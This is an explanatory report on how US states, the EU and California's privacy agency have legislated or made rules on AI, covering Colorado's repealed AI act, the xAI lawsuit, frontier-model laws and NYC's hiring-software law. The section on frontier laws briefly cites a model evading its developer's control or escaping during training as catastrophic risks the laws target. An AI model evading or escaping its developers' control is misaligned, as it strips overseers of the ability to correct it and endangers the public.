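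The AI Liability Directive would have helped people who had to prove fault under national law. It would have let courts order firms to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a firm had broken a relevant duty, courts could sometimes have presumed that the breach caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission said it saw no prospect of agreement on the bill and planned to withdraw it. Axel Voss, the German conservative who led work on the bill in Parliament, opposed the withdrawal.

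The general bill had advantages besides being a general law. The 1985 law had been in force for decades, and governments broadly agreed that it needed to cover software. The AI bill would have interfered with national rules on fault, and some governments and businesses doubted that it was necessary once the product directive and the AI Act were in place. By 2025 the Commission was also trying to reduce regulation to help European companies compete. The different outcomes are therefore weak evidence that general laws pass more easily than AI laws, especially since the AI Act had passed the year before.

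The withdrawal leaves a gap for people whom AI harms without injuring them or damaging their property. If the bank's software wrongly rejects a loan applicant, she cannot use the Product Liability Directive to recover the money she lost. If the bank misused her data, she could seek compensation under the GDPR, including for distress. She could also seek compensation under national law on discrimination or negligence. For many of those claims, she would have to prove how the software caused her loss.

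## Why have US states chosen different kinds of law for AI?

US states have put AI rules into consumer-protection codes, privacy acts and statutes of their own, largely depending on the harm they wanted to prevent. Most of these laws cover one sector or use, such as hiring or chatbots, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). Colorado passed a broader act in 2024, covering important decisions about people in fields from lending to health care. In May 2026, before it took effect, legislators replaced it with a much lighter act but kept the same vehicle, putting the new act in the same part of the same code.

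### One bill for two states

Robert Rodriguez, the majority leader of Colorado's Senate, worked with James Maroney, a state senator in Connecticut, on identical bills that other states or Congress could use as a model. As Colorado's version, SB 24-205, approached its final votes, Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, announced that he would veto his state's bill. Rodriguez went ahead, even though Colorado would be the only state with such a law and Governor Jared Polis's administration wanted a task force instead. The House passed the bill 41–22 and the Senate passed it 28–7, according to The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024), an article on a Colorado business news site.

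The bill aimed to prevent algorithmic discrimination, in which software unlawfully treats people worse because of characteristics such as race, age or disability. It applied to high-risk AI systems used in decisions such as whether to hire someone or approve a loan. Developers would have had to tell deployers how they trained a system and describe its risks of discrimination. Deployers would have had to run a risk-management programme, review their systems every year, tell people when AI was involved in a decision about them, and offer an appeal.

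Legislators added these duties to the Colorado Consumer Protection Act as a new Part 17. They probably chose that act partly because the attorney general could already write rules under it and sue businesses for deceptive trade practices. Colorado therefore did not need to set up an AI regulator.

The law also appeared to cost the state almost nothing. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 26-189 Fiscal Note* (2026) reports that the 2024 estimate included no money for any agency, because analysts assumed the act would not apply to the state's existing computer systems. Software companies then added generative AI to many ordinary products, and the state's technology office had to catalogue the ones that agencies used and assess their risks.

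### Two years of second thoughts

Polis, a former internet entrepreneur, signed the bill "with reservations" on 17 May 2024. His signing letter warned of a "complex compliance regime" and argued that different rules in each state could discourage innovation and competition. He wanted a federal law. If Congress did not pass one, he wanted Colorado's legislators to amend the act before it took effect in February 2026.

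Businesses were especially worried that Colorado would be acting alone. Ruthie Barko of TechNet, a technology trade group, told The Sum & Substance that the sponsors had made some improvements but that most of the industry's concerns remained. Companies said the reporting duties could discourage people from starting or expanding businesses in the state. The attorney general's office, by contrast, testified that the bill had too few safeguards.

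Four weeks after the signing, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and Rodriguez said in a joint statement that they wanted to revise the act. In their 2025 session, legislators could not agree on how to revise it. That May, Polis, Weiser and three of the state's members of Congress asked for a delay until January 2027, but in a special session in August, legislators delayed the start only until 30 June 2026.

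Governor Polis then convened a task force, which met for about six months and published a new framework, according to Colorado House Democrats. He released draft legislation in March 2026. It was difficult to decide who should be liable when software discriminates. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that the draft made the developer liable if the deployer had used the software as designed. The deployer would be liable if it had modified the software or used it in a way the developer did not intend.

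### The xAI lawsuit

On 9 April 2026 xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued Weiser in federal court. The company argued that the act compelled speech, regulated businesses outside Colorado, was too vague, and violated the constitutional right to equal protection, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. It said that the duty to prevent discrimination would force developers to change their models' outputs to suit the state's views.

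Two weeks later, the US Justice Department asked to join the case with its own equal-protection claim. The court agreed, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026). The National Law Review described the intervention as the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law under President Trump's executive order of December 2025.

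Weiser agreed to a pause, and on 27 April the court ordered him not to enforce the act until 14 days after it ruled on xAI's next request for an injunction. The order also covered any replacement that legislators passed that session. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) put xAI's deadline at 11 June, whereas the National Law Review put it at 28 days after the state adopted its final rules. According to Gibson's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026), the case was still open on 1 June. It could delay enforcement of the new law too.

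### What the 2026 act removed

Rodriguez and his co-sponsors introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May, according to FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Polis signed it on 14 May, less than seven weeks before the old act was due to take effect.

The bill dealt only with AI, yet the public had little time to examine it. Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB26-189* (2026) records that the Senate's business committee heard 23 witnesses in just over an hour on 5 May. Twelve supported the bill, ten wanted amendments, one was neutral and nobody opposed it. The supporters included the state's branch of the American Civil Liberties Union and the Colorado Technology Association, while the Colorado Chamber of Commerce and Consumer Reports asked for changes. The committee approved the bill by five votes to none. The task force had done much of the bargaining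 beforehand, rather as committee staff do when they prepare additions to omnibus bills in Congress, and anyone outside those talks had only four days to read the bill before the hearing.

| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Developers and deployers must take reasonable care to prevent it | No separate duty, but existing discrimination law applies |
| Risk programme and impact assessments | Required of deployers | Removed |
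| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Required | Removed |
| Developer's documents for deployers | Include an assessment of discrimination risks | Cover intended uses, types of training data and known limits |
| Notice that software is involved | Required | Required, but a prominent public notice is enough |
| After an unfavourable decision | Reasons, correction of data and an appeal | Explanation within 30 days, correction of data, and human review where commercially reasonable |

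Suppose a large property company rejects a prospective tenant because screening software gave her a low score. Under the 2026 act, the company must explain the decision and the software's part in it. If the software counted the eviction of someone else with the same name, she can ask the company to correct the record, but she has no right to have the score itself corrected. She can also ask for a review by a trained person who can overrule the decision and does not simply defer to the software. The company can refuse if a review would not be commercially reasonable.

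Under the 2024 act, the company would also have had to check whether the software was unfairly rejecting groups such as disabled applicants. The new act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, does not require anyone to check for this. If the applicant suspects discrimination, she can still sue under existing law, and the new act requires courts to divide the fault between developer and deployer. It also voids contract terms that would make one of them pay for the other's discrimination.

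The act treats insurers as complying in their insurance business if they are subject to Colorado's separate law on insurance algorithms. It also exempts most decisions, other than employment decisions, by health-care organisations subject to federal health-privacy law. The Colorado Hospital Association testified in favour of the bill.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a digital-rights group, objected to these exemptions and to the loss of the testing requirements. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) adds that only the attorney general can enforce the act, so individuals cannot sue companies for breaking it. Rodriguez, who had sponsored both acts, defended the change, calling the first act "pretty aggressive" and saying he had perhaps been a little ahead of his time, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace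 2024 law* (2026). His co-sponsor James Coleman, the Senate president, said the new bill protected consumers in a way that businesses could reasonably comply with, according to Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*.

Although the act is in the consumer code, it takes its definitions of "consumer" and "personal data" from Colorado's privacy act. The privacy act does not count employees and job applicants as consumers, so the drafters had to add them back. The privacy act also has its own rules on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone or make predictions about them, and it lets people opt out of profiling in some cases. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the new act does not explain how the two sets of rules interact. A lender or landlord in Colorado may therefore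 have to satisfy both for one decision.

### The attorney general's rules

The attorney general must adopt rules on explanations and consumer rights by 1 January 2027, the day the act takes effect. Legislators gave his department $46,190 for this, enough to pay for two-fifths of a lawyer's time for a year.

The Colorado Department of Law published its proposed rules on 11 August and asked for views on when software "materially influences" a decision, because the act applies only to software that does. Its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two tests. Under the broader one, a score would count as a material influence unless its effect on the decision was trivial. Under the narrower one, it might not count if other information played a much larger part.

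For example, a hiring manager might look at a software score, read the whole application carefully, and reject the applicant mainly because she lacked a required licence. The score could count under the broader test if it made some difference, but under the narrower test the employer would have a good argument that it did not count. Both versions presume that a score influenced the decision if the manager saw it and the outcome matched it, but the employer can produce evidence that it did not.

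The department chose the narrower test in a revised draft on 6 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) welcomed this for the US Chamber of Commerce but objected to the presumption. He argued that a manager who independently reaches the same conclusion as the software has not been influenced by it. He also opposed a rule that would make deployers name their sources of personal data, including particular data brokers and employers, because the act requires "types, categories, and sources".

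Businesses also wanted more time to comply. The department said the attorney general would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while firms adjusted. Crenshaw replied that such a statement does not bind future enforcement, and asked that the duties start at least 12 months after the rules were final. Technology and banking groups made similar complaints at the 26 October hearing, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. EPIC and two other consumer groups told the department that the draft still gave deployers ways to avoid responsibility.

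The task force's compromise left an important argument for the attorney general to settle. The act sets out the main duties itself, so it is not a skeleton bill, but the rules could greatly affect how many businesses must comply.

The same rulemaking covers chatbots. In 2026 legislators added a separate chatbot act to Part 17, with duties to estimate users' ages, protect teenagers from sexual content and simulated emotional dependence, and respond to signs of suicide risk. That act does not require the attorney general to write rules, but the Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026) explains that he can do so under his general powers in the consumer code. Canada chose an online-safety bill for similar duties and would need a new commission to enforce them.

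### Connecticut keeps privacy and AI apart

Maroney kept working on an AI bill in Connecticut. The state Senate passed one in 2024 and another in 2025, but Lamont still objected and the House never voted on either.

The legislature did pass a separate privacy bill in 2025, SB 1295, which amended Connecticut's privacy act with effect from July 2026. The act had let people opt out of profiling for significant decisions only if the decision was solely automated. The amendment extended this right to any automated decision with a significant effect. It also lets people ask for the reasons behind such a decision and question the result, and it requires businesses to assess the risks of this kind of profiling. Businesses must also state in their privacy notices whether they use personal data to train large language models, the technology behind most chatbots.

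Connecticut began requiring impact assessments through its privacy act a few weeks after Colorado had repealed a similar duty in its consumer code. Connecticut's legislators were considering a privacy bill and an AI bill at the same time in 2025, so they did not necessarily move the duty into the privacy bill because they could not pass the AI bill, though the timing fits that explanation. They may simply have been bringing the state's privacy law up to date, since Minnesota's 2024 privacy law already let people question the results of profiling. The AI bills also contained measures unrelated to personal data, such as public training courses in AI, which would have been out of place in a privacy act.

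In 2026 Connecticut enacted two of Maroney's bills, SB 4 on privacy and SB 5 on AI. Separate bills had already made a difference in 2025, when the privacy changes passed and the AI bill failed. Canada's government had put both subjects in Bill C-27, and neither became law. The comparison is only rough, because Connecticut's legislators were amending a recent privacy act and did not face a dispute like Canada's over a tribunal.

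### Separate acts for frontier models

California, New York and Illinois have passed standalone laws on frontier models. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties, including publishing a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The act defines this as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only certain causes count, such as a model helping someone make biological weapons or evading its developer's control. All developers covered by the act must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, and cannot punish employees who raise concerns about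 catastrophic risks.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) reports that the New York law will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

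These duties would be hard to put into a privacy law without changing what the law is about. Colorado's 2026 act, which uses a privacy-style definition, covers software only if it processes personal data and its output helps someone make a decision about an individual. A model that gave a terrorist instructions for making a virus could cause enormous harm without doing either.

Consumer law has a different problem, because the victims of an attack may never have dealt with the model's developer. A right to an explanation within 30 days would be of little use to them. The harm could also occur before the developer had a product to sell, if a model escaped during training or someone stole it. The frontier laws therefore base the developer's duties on how powerful its model is, and require it to report to officials as well as to the public.

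Consumer law can still help in some cases. For instance, an attorney general might be able to sue a developer for deception if it lied to customers about its safety tests. Legislators can also put almost any rule into a commercial code. New York placed the RAISE Act in its General Business Law, which also contains the state's main ban on deceptive practices. The act is still standalone in practice because it has its own definitions, duties and penalties, and does not depend on a consumer being harmed or misled.

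### Why Colorado changed course

The choice of legislative vehicle explains very little of Colorado's reversal, because both acts belong to Part 17 of the state's consumer code, both treat a violation as a deceptive trade practice, and the attorney general enforces both. The code can support more than duties to inform people, since legislators put a duty of care there in 2024.

California made a similar retreat with a standalone bill. Its first frontier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Its successor, SB 53, relies mainly on published frameworks and incident reports. In both states, a governor worried about the effect on the technology industry, and legislators settled for more transparency and fewer duties to prevent harm.

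Lobbying and the governor's doubts explain more. Businesses objected before Polis signed the first act, and he repeated many of their arguments in his signing letter. The task force then produced a compromise that both the Colorado Technology Association and the ACLU could support. The industry did not get everything it wanted, since consumer advocates kept human review and won the ban on contracts that shift the blame for discrimination. Some advocates may also have preferred a weaker law to another delay or a defeat in court.

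The cost of compliance was a powerful argument, but nobody could measure it because the 2024 act never took effect. As late as October 2026, Crenshaw was asking the department to publish an estimate of the new rules' cost to businesses.

Federal pressure came too late to start the reversal. In June 2024, about 18 months before Trump's executive order, Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez announced that they wanted changes, and Polis released his draft before xAI sued. Polis had also supported a proposed ten-year federal ban on state AI regulation, so he already thought the act went too far. But the lawsuit may have made a quick deal easier. The Justice Department challenged the rules on discrimination, and the replacement removed their central duty of care. EPIC noted that this could make some or all of the claims moot.

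The vehicle did make the replacement simpler, because Part 17 was self-contained. Legislators could repeal it and write a new version in two weeks without reopening the privacy act or the rest of the consumer code. The long wait before the AI law took effect probably mattered more. Polis had praised the original 21 months as time to improve the law, and the later delay gave its opponents another regular session to replace it before any business had to comply.

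## What happens when an agency writes AI rules under an existing law?

Colorado's legislators wrote the main duties into their AI act and left some definitions to the attorney general. California's privacy act leaves far more to a regulator, because it orders the state's privacy agency to write rules on automated decision-making technology (ADMT) without defining the term. The agency worked on the rules for almost two and a half years, while its board argued about whether the agency was regulating privacy or AI.

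### Why legislatures delegate

Legislatures give agencies the power to make rules partly because agency staff know more about technical subjects. Staff can spend months working out what a lender should tell a rejected applicant, while legislators have hundreds of other bills to vote on. An agency can also change a rule without waiting for the legislature to take up a bill. Another motive is to avoid blame. Legislators can take credit for ordering protection against unfair software, then side with the businesses that complain about the agency's rules.

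In *Delegating Powers*, Epstein and O'Halloran (1999) compare Congress to a company deciding whether to make a part itself or buy it from a supplier. Congress can write detailed law in its committees or leave the details to an agency. Committees may be slow, badly informed, or full of members with a special interest in the subject. But an agency may have different aims from the legislators who gave it power, and a statute, like a supply contract, cannot anticipate every situation. The drawbacks of each method vary from case to case. Epstein and O'Halloran found that Congress gave agencies less discretion when the president belonged to the other party.

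Bull (2025), in *The Once and Future Legislature*, examined the statutory instructions behind two years of major federal regulations. He disputes the idea that Congress cannot give agencies detailed instructions. His publisher, the Pacific Legal Foundation, campaigns to limit the power of agencies.

### What limits an agency

An agency has only the powers that a statute gives it. The US Constitution requires Congress to give some guidance when it delegates those powers. Regulation's *Power Without Responsibility* (1995) recounts how the Supreme Court struck down a New Deal law for delegating too much, then upheld very broad delegations covering particular industries. This constitutional limit now rarely stops an agency, so most disputes are about what the statute means.

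A California agency must publish its draft rules, accept comments for at least 45 days, answer them in writing, and estimate the economic effects of major rules. If it then makes substantial changes, it must take comments for at least another 15 days. The Office of Administrative Law, a separate state body, checks that the rules are clear and that the agency had authority to make them. Businesses can still challenge the rules in court.

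The US Supreme Court changed how federal judges handle challenges to agency rules in *Loper Bright* (2024). For 40 years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, courts had accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute, even if they would have interpreted it differently. Judges must now decide for themselves what the statute means, though they can still consider the agency's view. Congress can still give an agency discretion, for example to define a term. When it does, the court checks that the agency stayed within that discretion and acted reasonably.

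The ruling makes it riskier for federal agencies to apply old statutes to AI. In February 2024, for instance, the Federal Communications Commission decided that a 1991 law restricting calls with an "artificial" voice covers AI-generated voices. That reading seems natural, and a judge might well agree with it, but the commission can no longer rely on a court to accept it merely because it is reasonable. An agency that used a general ban on unfair practices to require tests of AI models would be in a weaker position.

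California's courts apply their own rules, not *Loper Bright*, when they review a state agency under state law. They generally ask whether a regulation is within the power the statute gave the agency and reasonably necessary for the statute's purpose. Lawyers in California therefore argued mostly about what the privacy act had directed the agency to do.

### An instruction without a definition

California passed its Consumer Privacy Act in 2018. Voters strengthened it in November 2020 by approving Proposition 24, which also created the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA), with a board of five appointed members. One clause of the proposition required the agency to write rules on businesses' use of automated decision-making technology (ADMT), including profiling. The rules had to cover people's rights to learn how a business uses the technology on them and to opt out. Because voters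 delegated this power to the agency, legislators' wish to avoid blame cannot explain the delegation.

The agency invited preliminary comments in February 2023, according to CPPA's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology (ADMT)*. By March 2024, the early drafts would have required a risk assessment from businesses that trained AI models for uses such as making significant decisions about people or generating deepfakes, as IAPP's *After contentious meeting, CPPA moves AI rules forward* reports. The drafts also covered many tools that only helped a person decide. In CPPA's *Draft Initial Statement of Reasons* (2024), published that July, ADMT included technology used to "substantially facilitate" human decisions.

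Alastair Mactaggart, a board member who had led the campaign for the privacy act and helped write Proposition 24, became the drafts' most persistent critic. In March 2024 he said that the drafts would make nearly every business covered by the act carry out a risk assessment, and that the agency should concentrate on the greatest risks instead. Another member, Vinhcent Le, replied that Californians deserved stronger rights than people in Colorado. The board voted 3–2 to continue, with Mactaggart and Lydia de la Torre against.

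In November 2024 the board voted 4–1 to begin formal rulemaking, with Mactaggart opposed. Business groups objected to an estimated cost of $3.5 billion and wanted the agency to wait for legislators to deal with AI. Drew Liebert, a board member who had worked in the legislature, thought legislators would deliberate less thoroughly, according to IAPP's *CPPA to initiate formal ADMT rulemaking process*.

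### Comments from 626 people and groups

The comment period opened on 22 November 2024, and the agency extended it to 19 February 2025 after the Los Angeles wildfires. At the agency's April board meeting, a staff lawyer reported 630 submissions from 626 commenters, filling more than 1,664 pages (transcript, CPPA 2025). About 430 came from a letter-writing campaign that supported the draft rules, around 165 from industry, and 13 from consumer advocates and other civil society groups.

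These numbers are a poor guide to public opinion. Jennifer Urban, who chaired the board, pointed out that 56 labour, consumer and civil liberties groups had agreed on a single comment. She said she asked commenters to explain how a rule would affect them and to suggest alternative wording, so one detailed comment could be more useful than dozens of short ones.

In *Public Comment on ADMT Regulations* (2025), a letter on the legislature's letterhead, 18 legislators from both parties wrote that the agency "does not have authority to regulate any AI" and cited an estimate that the rules would initially eliminate 98,000 jobs. Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin, the lead signatory, told Bloomberg Law that the California Chamber of Commerce had drafted the letter (*California Lawmakers Recruited to Fight Privacy Agency's AI Rule*, 2025). The Chamber's role does not make the legal argument wrong, but it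 makes the letter weak evidence that the legislators reached their view independently of industry.

At the April meeting, Mactaggart said the comments had put the agency on notice that businesses would sue. He listed six likely legal challenges. Two were that the risk assessments, and the notices businesses would have to give people before using ADMT, would compel speech in breach of the First Amendment. He asked for a public report on the risks and a pause in the rulemaking until it was ready. Urban replied that the agency's lawyers had been considering these issues from the beginning. Phil Laird, the general counsel, said that staff had given the board confidential legal advice on them several times.

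### Did the agency exceed its mandate?

Mactaggart argued that the agency was regulating AI "through the back door of privacy". He said that the clauses on ADMT, risk assessments and cybersecurity took up three paragraphs of a 56-page measure, yet the draft rules would have regulated nearly every use of AI on people. Another board member, Jeffrey Worthe, doubted that a measure from 2020 could have been meant to regulate AI, which he and most consumers knew very little about at the time. He suggested removing the ADMT rules altogether.

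CalChamber (2025), California's chamber of commerce, added that the draft intruded on work by the legislature and the governor. The 18 legislators noted that Governor Gavin Newsom had signed almost 20 AI bills in 2024. If the agency also wrote broad AI rules, businesses could face one set of definitions in those rules and another in the new laws.

Urban replied that the statute required the rules. Leaving out ADMT would expose the board to a different legal risk. The chamber had already sued the agency over an earlier set of privacy rules, and Urban said one claim was that the agency had issued its regulations too late. TechEquity (2025) and other groups urged the board to continue as the voters had directed, and Consumer Reports (2025) considered the rules well within the agency's authority.

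The wording of the act supports the agency on decisions about people. Mactaggart told the board that he and the other drafters had taken the ADMT language from the GDPR but left out the word "solely", because a limit to solely automated decisions would have created a huge loophole. He now regretted the omission, but his regret does not change the statute, which voters approved without "solely". Lenders and employers were already using software to assess applicants in 2020, so it also matters little that few people were discussing AI then.

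The legislators' claim that the agency could not regulate AI at all was too broad. In *FSOR Appendix B*, the CPPA responded to similar comments by saying that the act protects privacy "regardless of the particular technology at issue". The legislature itself had just amended the act, effective January 2025, so that personal information could include data held in an AI system that can reproduce it.

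The agency's case was weaker on advertising. The draft would have let people opt out when a business profiled its own customers to show them advertisements. Mactaggart said that Proposition 24 was deliberately written to allow this kind of advertising and to restrict the sale or sharing of data with other businesses instead. A court might have agreed that the agency was replacing a choice already written into the statute.

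### What the board cut

The board agreed on most of the cuts at its 4 April meeting, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Privacy Agency Cuts Back AI Rules Amid Tech Pressure* (2025). Perkins Coie's *CPPA Signals Significant Revisions Ahead* reports that these cuts included every reference to AI in the rules on when training a system requires a risk assessment. The agency published the new text on 9 May, with the following changes.

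| | November 2024 draft | May 2025 text |
|---|---|---|
| References to AI | Defined AI and named it in several duties | Removed |
| Software covered as ADMT | Tools that make decisions or substantially help people make them | Tools that make decisions without human involvement |
| Advertising to a business's own customers | People could opt out of profiling | Not covered by the ADMT rules |
| Significant decisions | Included insurance, criminal justice and essential goods | Left these out |
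| Risk assessments | Businesses send the agency a short version | Businesses send basic facts and confirm that they did the assessments |

The narrower definition of ADMT probably mattered much more than the removal of the word "AI". A lender that used an AI model to reject applicants automatically would still have to follow the rules. But it could avoid the ADMT duties by having an employee review the model's output alongside other relevant information, provided the employee understood the output and had authority to change the decision. The agency had moved much closer to covering only decisions made "solely" by automated means, a limit that the drafters of Proposition 24 had left out.

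Newsom's letter asking the agency to reduce the rules became public in late April. KQED's *Newsom Signals to California Privacy Watchdog That He's on Big Tech's Side* quotes him as saying that the agency could meet its obligations "without venturing into areas beyond its mandate". The board had agreed on the main cuts before the letter became public, so it cannot explain them. But Newsom wrote that his office had been raising these concerns with agency staff for a year, so he may have influenced the outcome earlier. Consumer Watchdog's *CA Privacy Agency Goes DOGE on Data Regulations for AI and Algorithms* blames Mactaggart's objections, industry lobbying and the letters from politicians.

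During the 24-day second comment period, 70 commenters submitted over 575 pages, according to National Law Review's *California Privacy Regulator Moves to Finalize Long-Awaited CCPA Regulations*. The agency made no further substantive changes. On 24 July 2025 the board voted 5–0 to adopt the rules. Mactaggart voted in favour, saying the board could always reconsider them, IAPP reported.

Neither side was satisfied. CalChamber (2025) complained that the board had apparently ignored requests from the governor and legislators, although the board had cut many provisions they objected to. EPIC said the agency had "hollowed out" the rules on risk assessments. A representative of California's labour unions warned that employers could still hand decisions about workers to software with little oversight.

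The Office of Administrative Law approved the rules on 22 September. They took effect in January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the ADMT duties, according to CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy*.

### What the cost estimates covered

The estimated direct cost to businesses over ten years fell from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion after the May changes, according to CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*. Most of the remaining cost had little to do with AI.

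| | Cost over ten years | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity audits | $3.438 billion | 71% |
| Risk assessments | $621 million | 13% |
| ADMT | $448 million | 9% |
| Other changes to privacy rules | $328 million | 7% |

The agency had combined these subjects in a single set of rules, much as a legislature might in an omnibus bill. Opponents of the ADMT rules could therefore quote the cost of the whole package, as the 18 legislators did with their figure of $3.5 billion for the first year.

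Some of the fall in estimated cost came from a changed assumption about cybersecurity audits rather than from the cuts. Existing law already required businesses to take reasonable security measures, so the agency now assumed that they all used a recognised security framework and would need 30% fewer hours for an audit.

The agency estimated that 10% of covered businesses, or 5,233 firms, would have to comply with the ADMT rules. The cost is about $86,000 per firm over ten years. The agency based the 10% figure on its own "knowledge and expertise", so the figure could easily be wrong.

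The agency predicted $282 billion in benefits over the same period from preventing cybercrime through audits and risk assessments. It put no monetary value on letting people understand or refuse an automated decision, so the estimates are of little help in judging whether the ADMT rules are worth their cost. Even so, California's businesses had a published figure they could dispute, while Colorado's legislators had only an estimate of the cost to the state government when they passed their first AI act.

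### How New York City narrowed its hiring law

Some commenters on California's final text warned that employers would avoid it by adding a little human involvement. They said this had already happened in New York City, where the council passed Local Law 144 on hiring software in 2021. Unlike California's privacy act, the law is about automated decisions, but the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection wrote the rules that settled much of its scope.

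Local Law 144 requires employers to have an independent auditor test certain hiring and promotion tools for race and sex bias every year. The auditor compares how often a tool selects people from each group. If it selects 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio for women is 21 divided by 30, or 0.7. US employment regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. Employers must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool, but the law does not forbid them to use a tool with a low ratio.

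The council applied the law to tools that "substantially assist or replace" a person's discretion. The department's 2023 rules defined this phrase narrowly. They cover an employer that relies solely on a tool's score, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a human decision.

Suppose an employer gives a software score 40% of the weight, an interview 30% and a written test 30%. The law applies because the score counts most. If the employer drops the written test and gives the interview 60%, the law no longer applies, unless the score can overrule the interviewer. The score has the same weight in both cases and could produce just as much bias.

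For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers, or about 5%, and notices to job applicants from 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have decided that their tools fell outside the rules. An outsider cannot tell which, because an employer that considers itself exempt does not have to explain why.

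Even the published information was often hard to use. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, a summary by one of the organisations behind the study, concluded that job seekers could not be expected to find the notices and audits. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) said that in September 2024 a crowd-sourced tracker listed reports from 25 companies. It put the penalties at $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, small sums for a large employer.

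In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The audit criticised how the department handled complaints and how accurately it checked employers. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* gives the audit period as July 2023 to June 2025. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations in the same group, according to the website AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 Statistics*.

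The comptroller's findings suggest that the narrow definition was only part of the problem. Some employers apparently failed to meet even the reduced duties, and the department missed these violations. The council shares responsibility because it wrote an ambiguous phrase into the law and set low penalties.

### How quickly a rule can disappear

A new administration can abandon an agency rule much faster than a legislature can usually repeal a statute. In January 2025, during President Biden's last week in office, the US Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule under existing export-control law. The rule would have limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy, but exempted 18 close allies and partners from most of the limits. It would also have required licences to export the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of some of the most powerful models.

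Most of the requirements were due to start on 15 May. On 13 May the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. Companies that had spent four months preparing no longer had to comply. Colorado's first AI act also never took effect, but its opponents needed two years and a vote in both chambers to replace it.

Agencies can issue or withdraw export controls especially quickly because the law exempts these controls from the usual requirement to take public comments first. To repeal its rules on automated decision-making technology, the California Privacy Protection Agency would normally have to publish a proposal, take comments and explain its reasons. It could weaken the rules sooner by enforcing them less. But if it repealed them, Proposition 24 would still require it to write rules on the subject.

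### Public comment and elected committees

The CPPA's process gave outsiders some advantages that Canadians did not have when Parliament considered AIDA. Outsiders could comment on the CPPA's full draft, and the agency had to take comments again after changing it substantially. In Canada, the minister released the wording of his amendments only after many witnesses had testified. Unlike a legislative committee, the CPPA also had to answer the objections it received, and its replies to the second round of comments alone run to 141 pages.

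An agency must reply to comments, but it doesn't have to change anything in response. In many of its replies, the CPPA said only that it disagreed and that its definition was clear. The second round of comments came after the board had settled the main questions, so commenters had little chance of reopening them. Industry also sent far more comments than civil society groups, although the same imbalance can occur among witnesses at a hearing.

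Legislators on a committee can question a witness, propose an amendment and force a vote on it. They also have to face voters, whereas the board members of the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) are appointed. These are good reasons to leave the largest choices, such as whether to regulate an activity at all, to legislators. But legislators don't always work carefully, as the hour-long hearing on Colorado's replacement AI act showed.

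Legislators can also change the law that limits the agency. The CPPA could not have used a privacy act to make frontier developers plan for catastrophic accidents, no matter how many comments it received. California's legislature imposed that requirement separately in SB 53, which Newsom signed in the same month that the ADMT rules received final approval.

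## What happens when AI provisions ride on budget, defence or data bills?

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives voted for a budget bill with a rider that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The vote came 11 days after a committee published the rider's wording. The ban would have been a form of preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. By comparison, California's privacy agency took more than two years to write its rules on automated decisions.

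### A ten-year ban in a tax bill

Republicans were passing the budget bill through reconciliation, a procedure that lets a simple majority of the Senate end debate, which normally takes 60 votes. Gould (2024) notes that majorities in a closely divided Congress have tried to use reconciliation for major policy on immigration, labour and climate. The budget bill could pass the Senate without the Democratic votes that an ordinary bill to preempt state AI laws would have needed.

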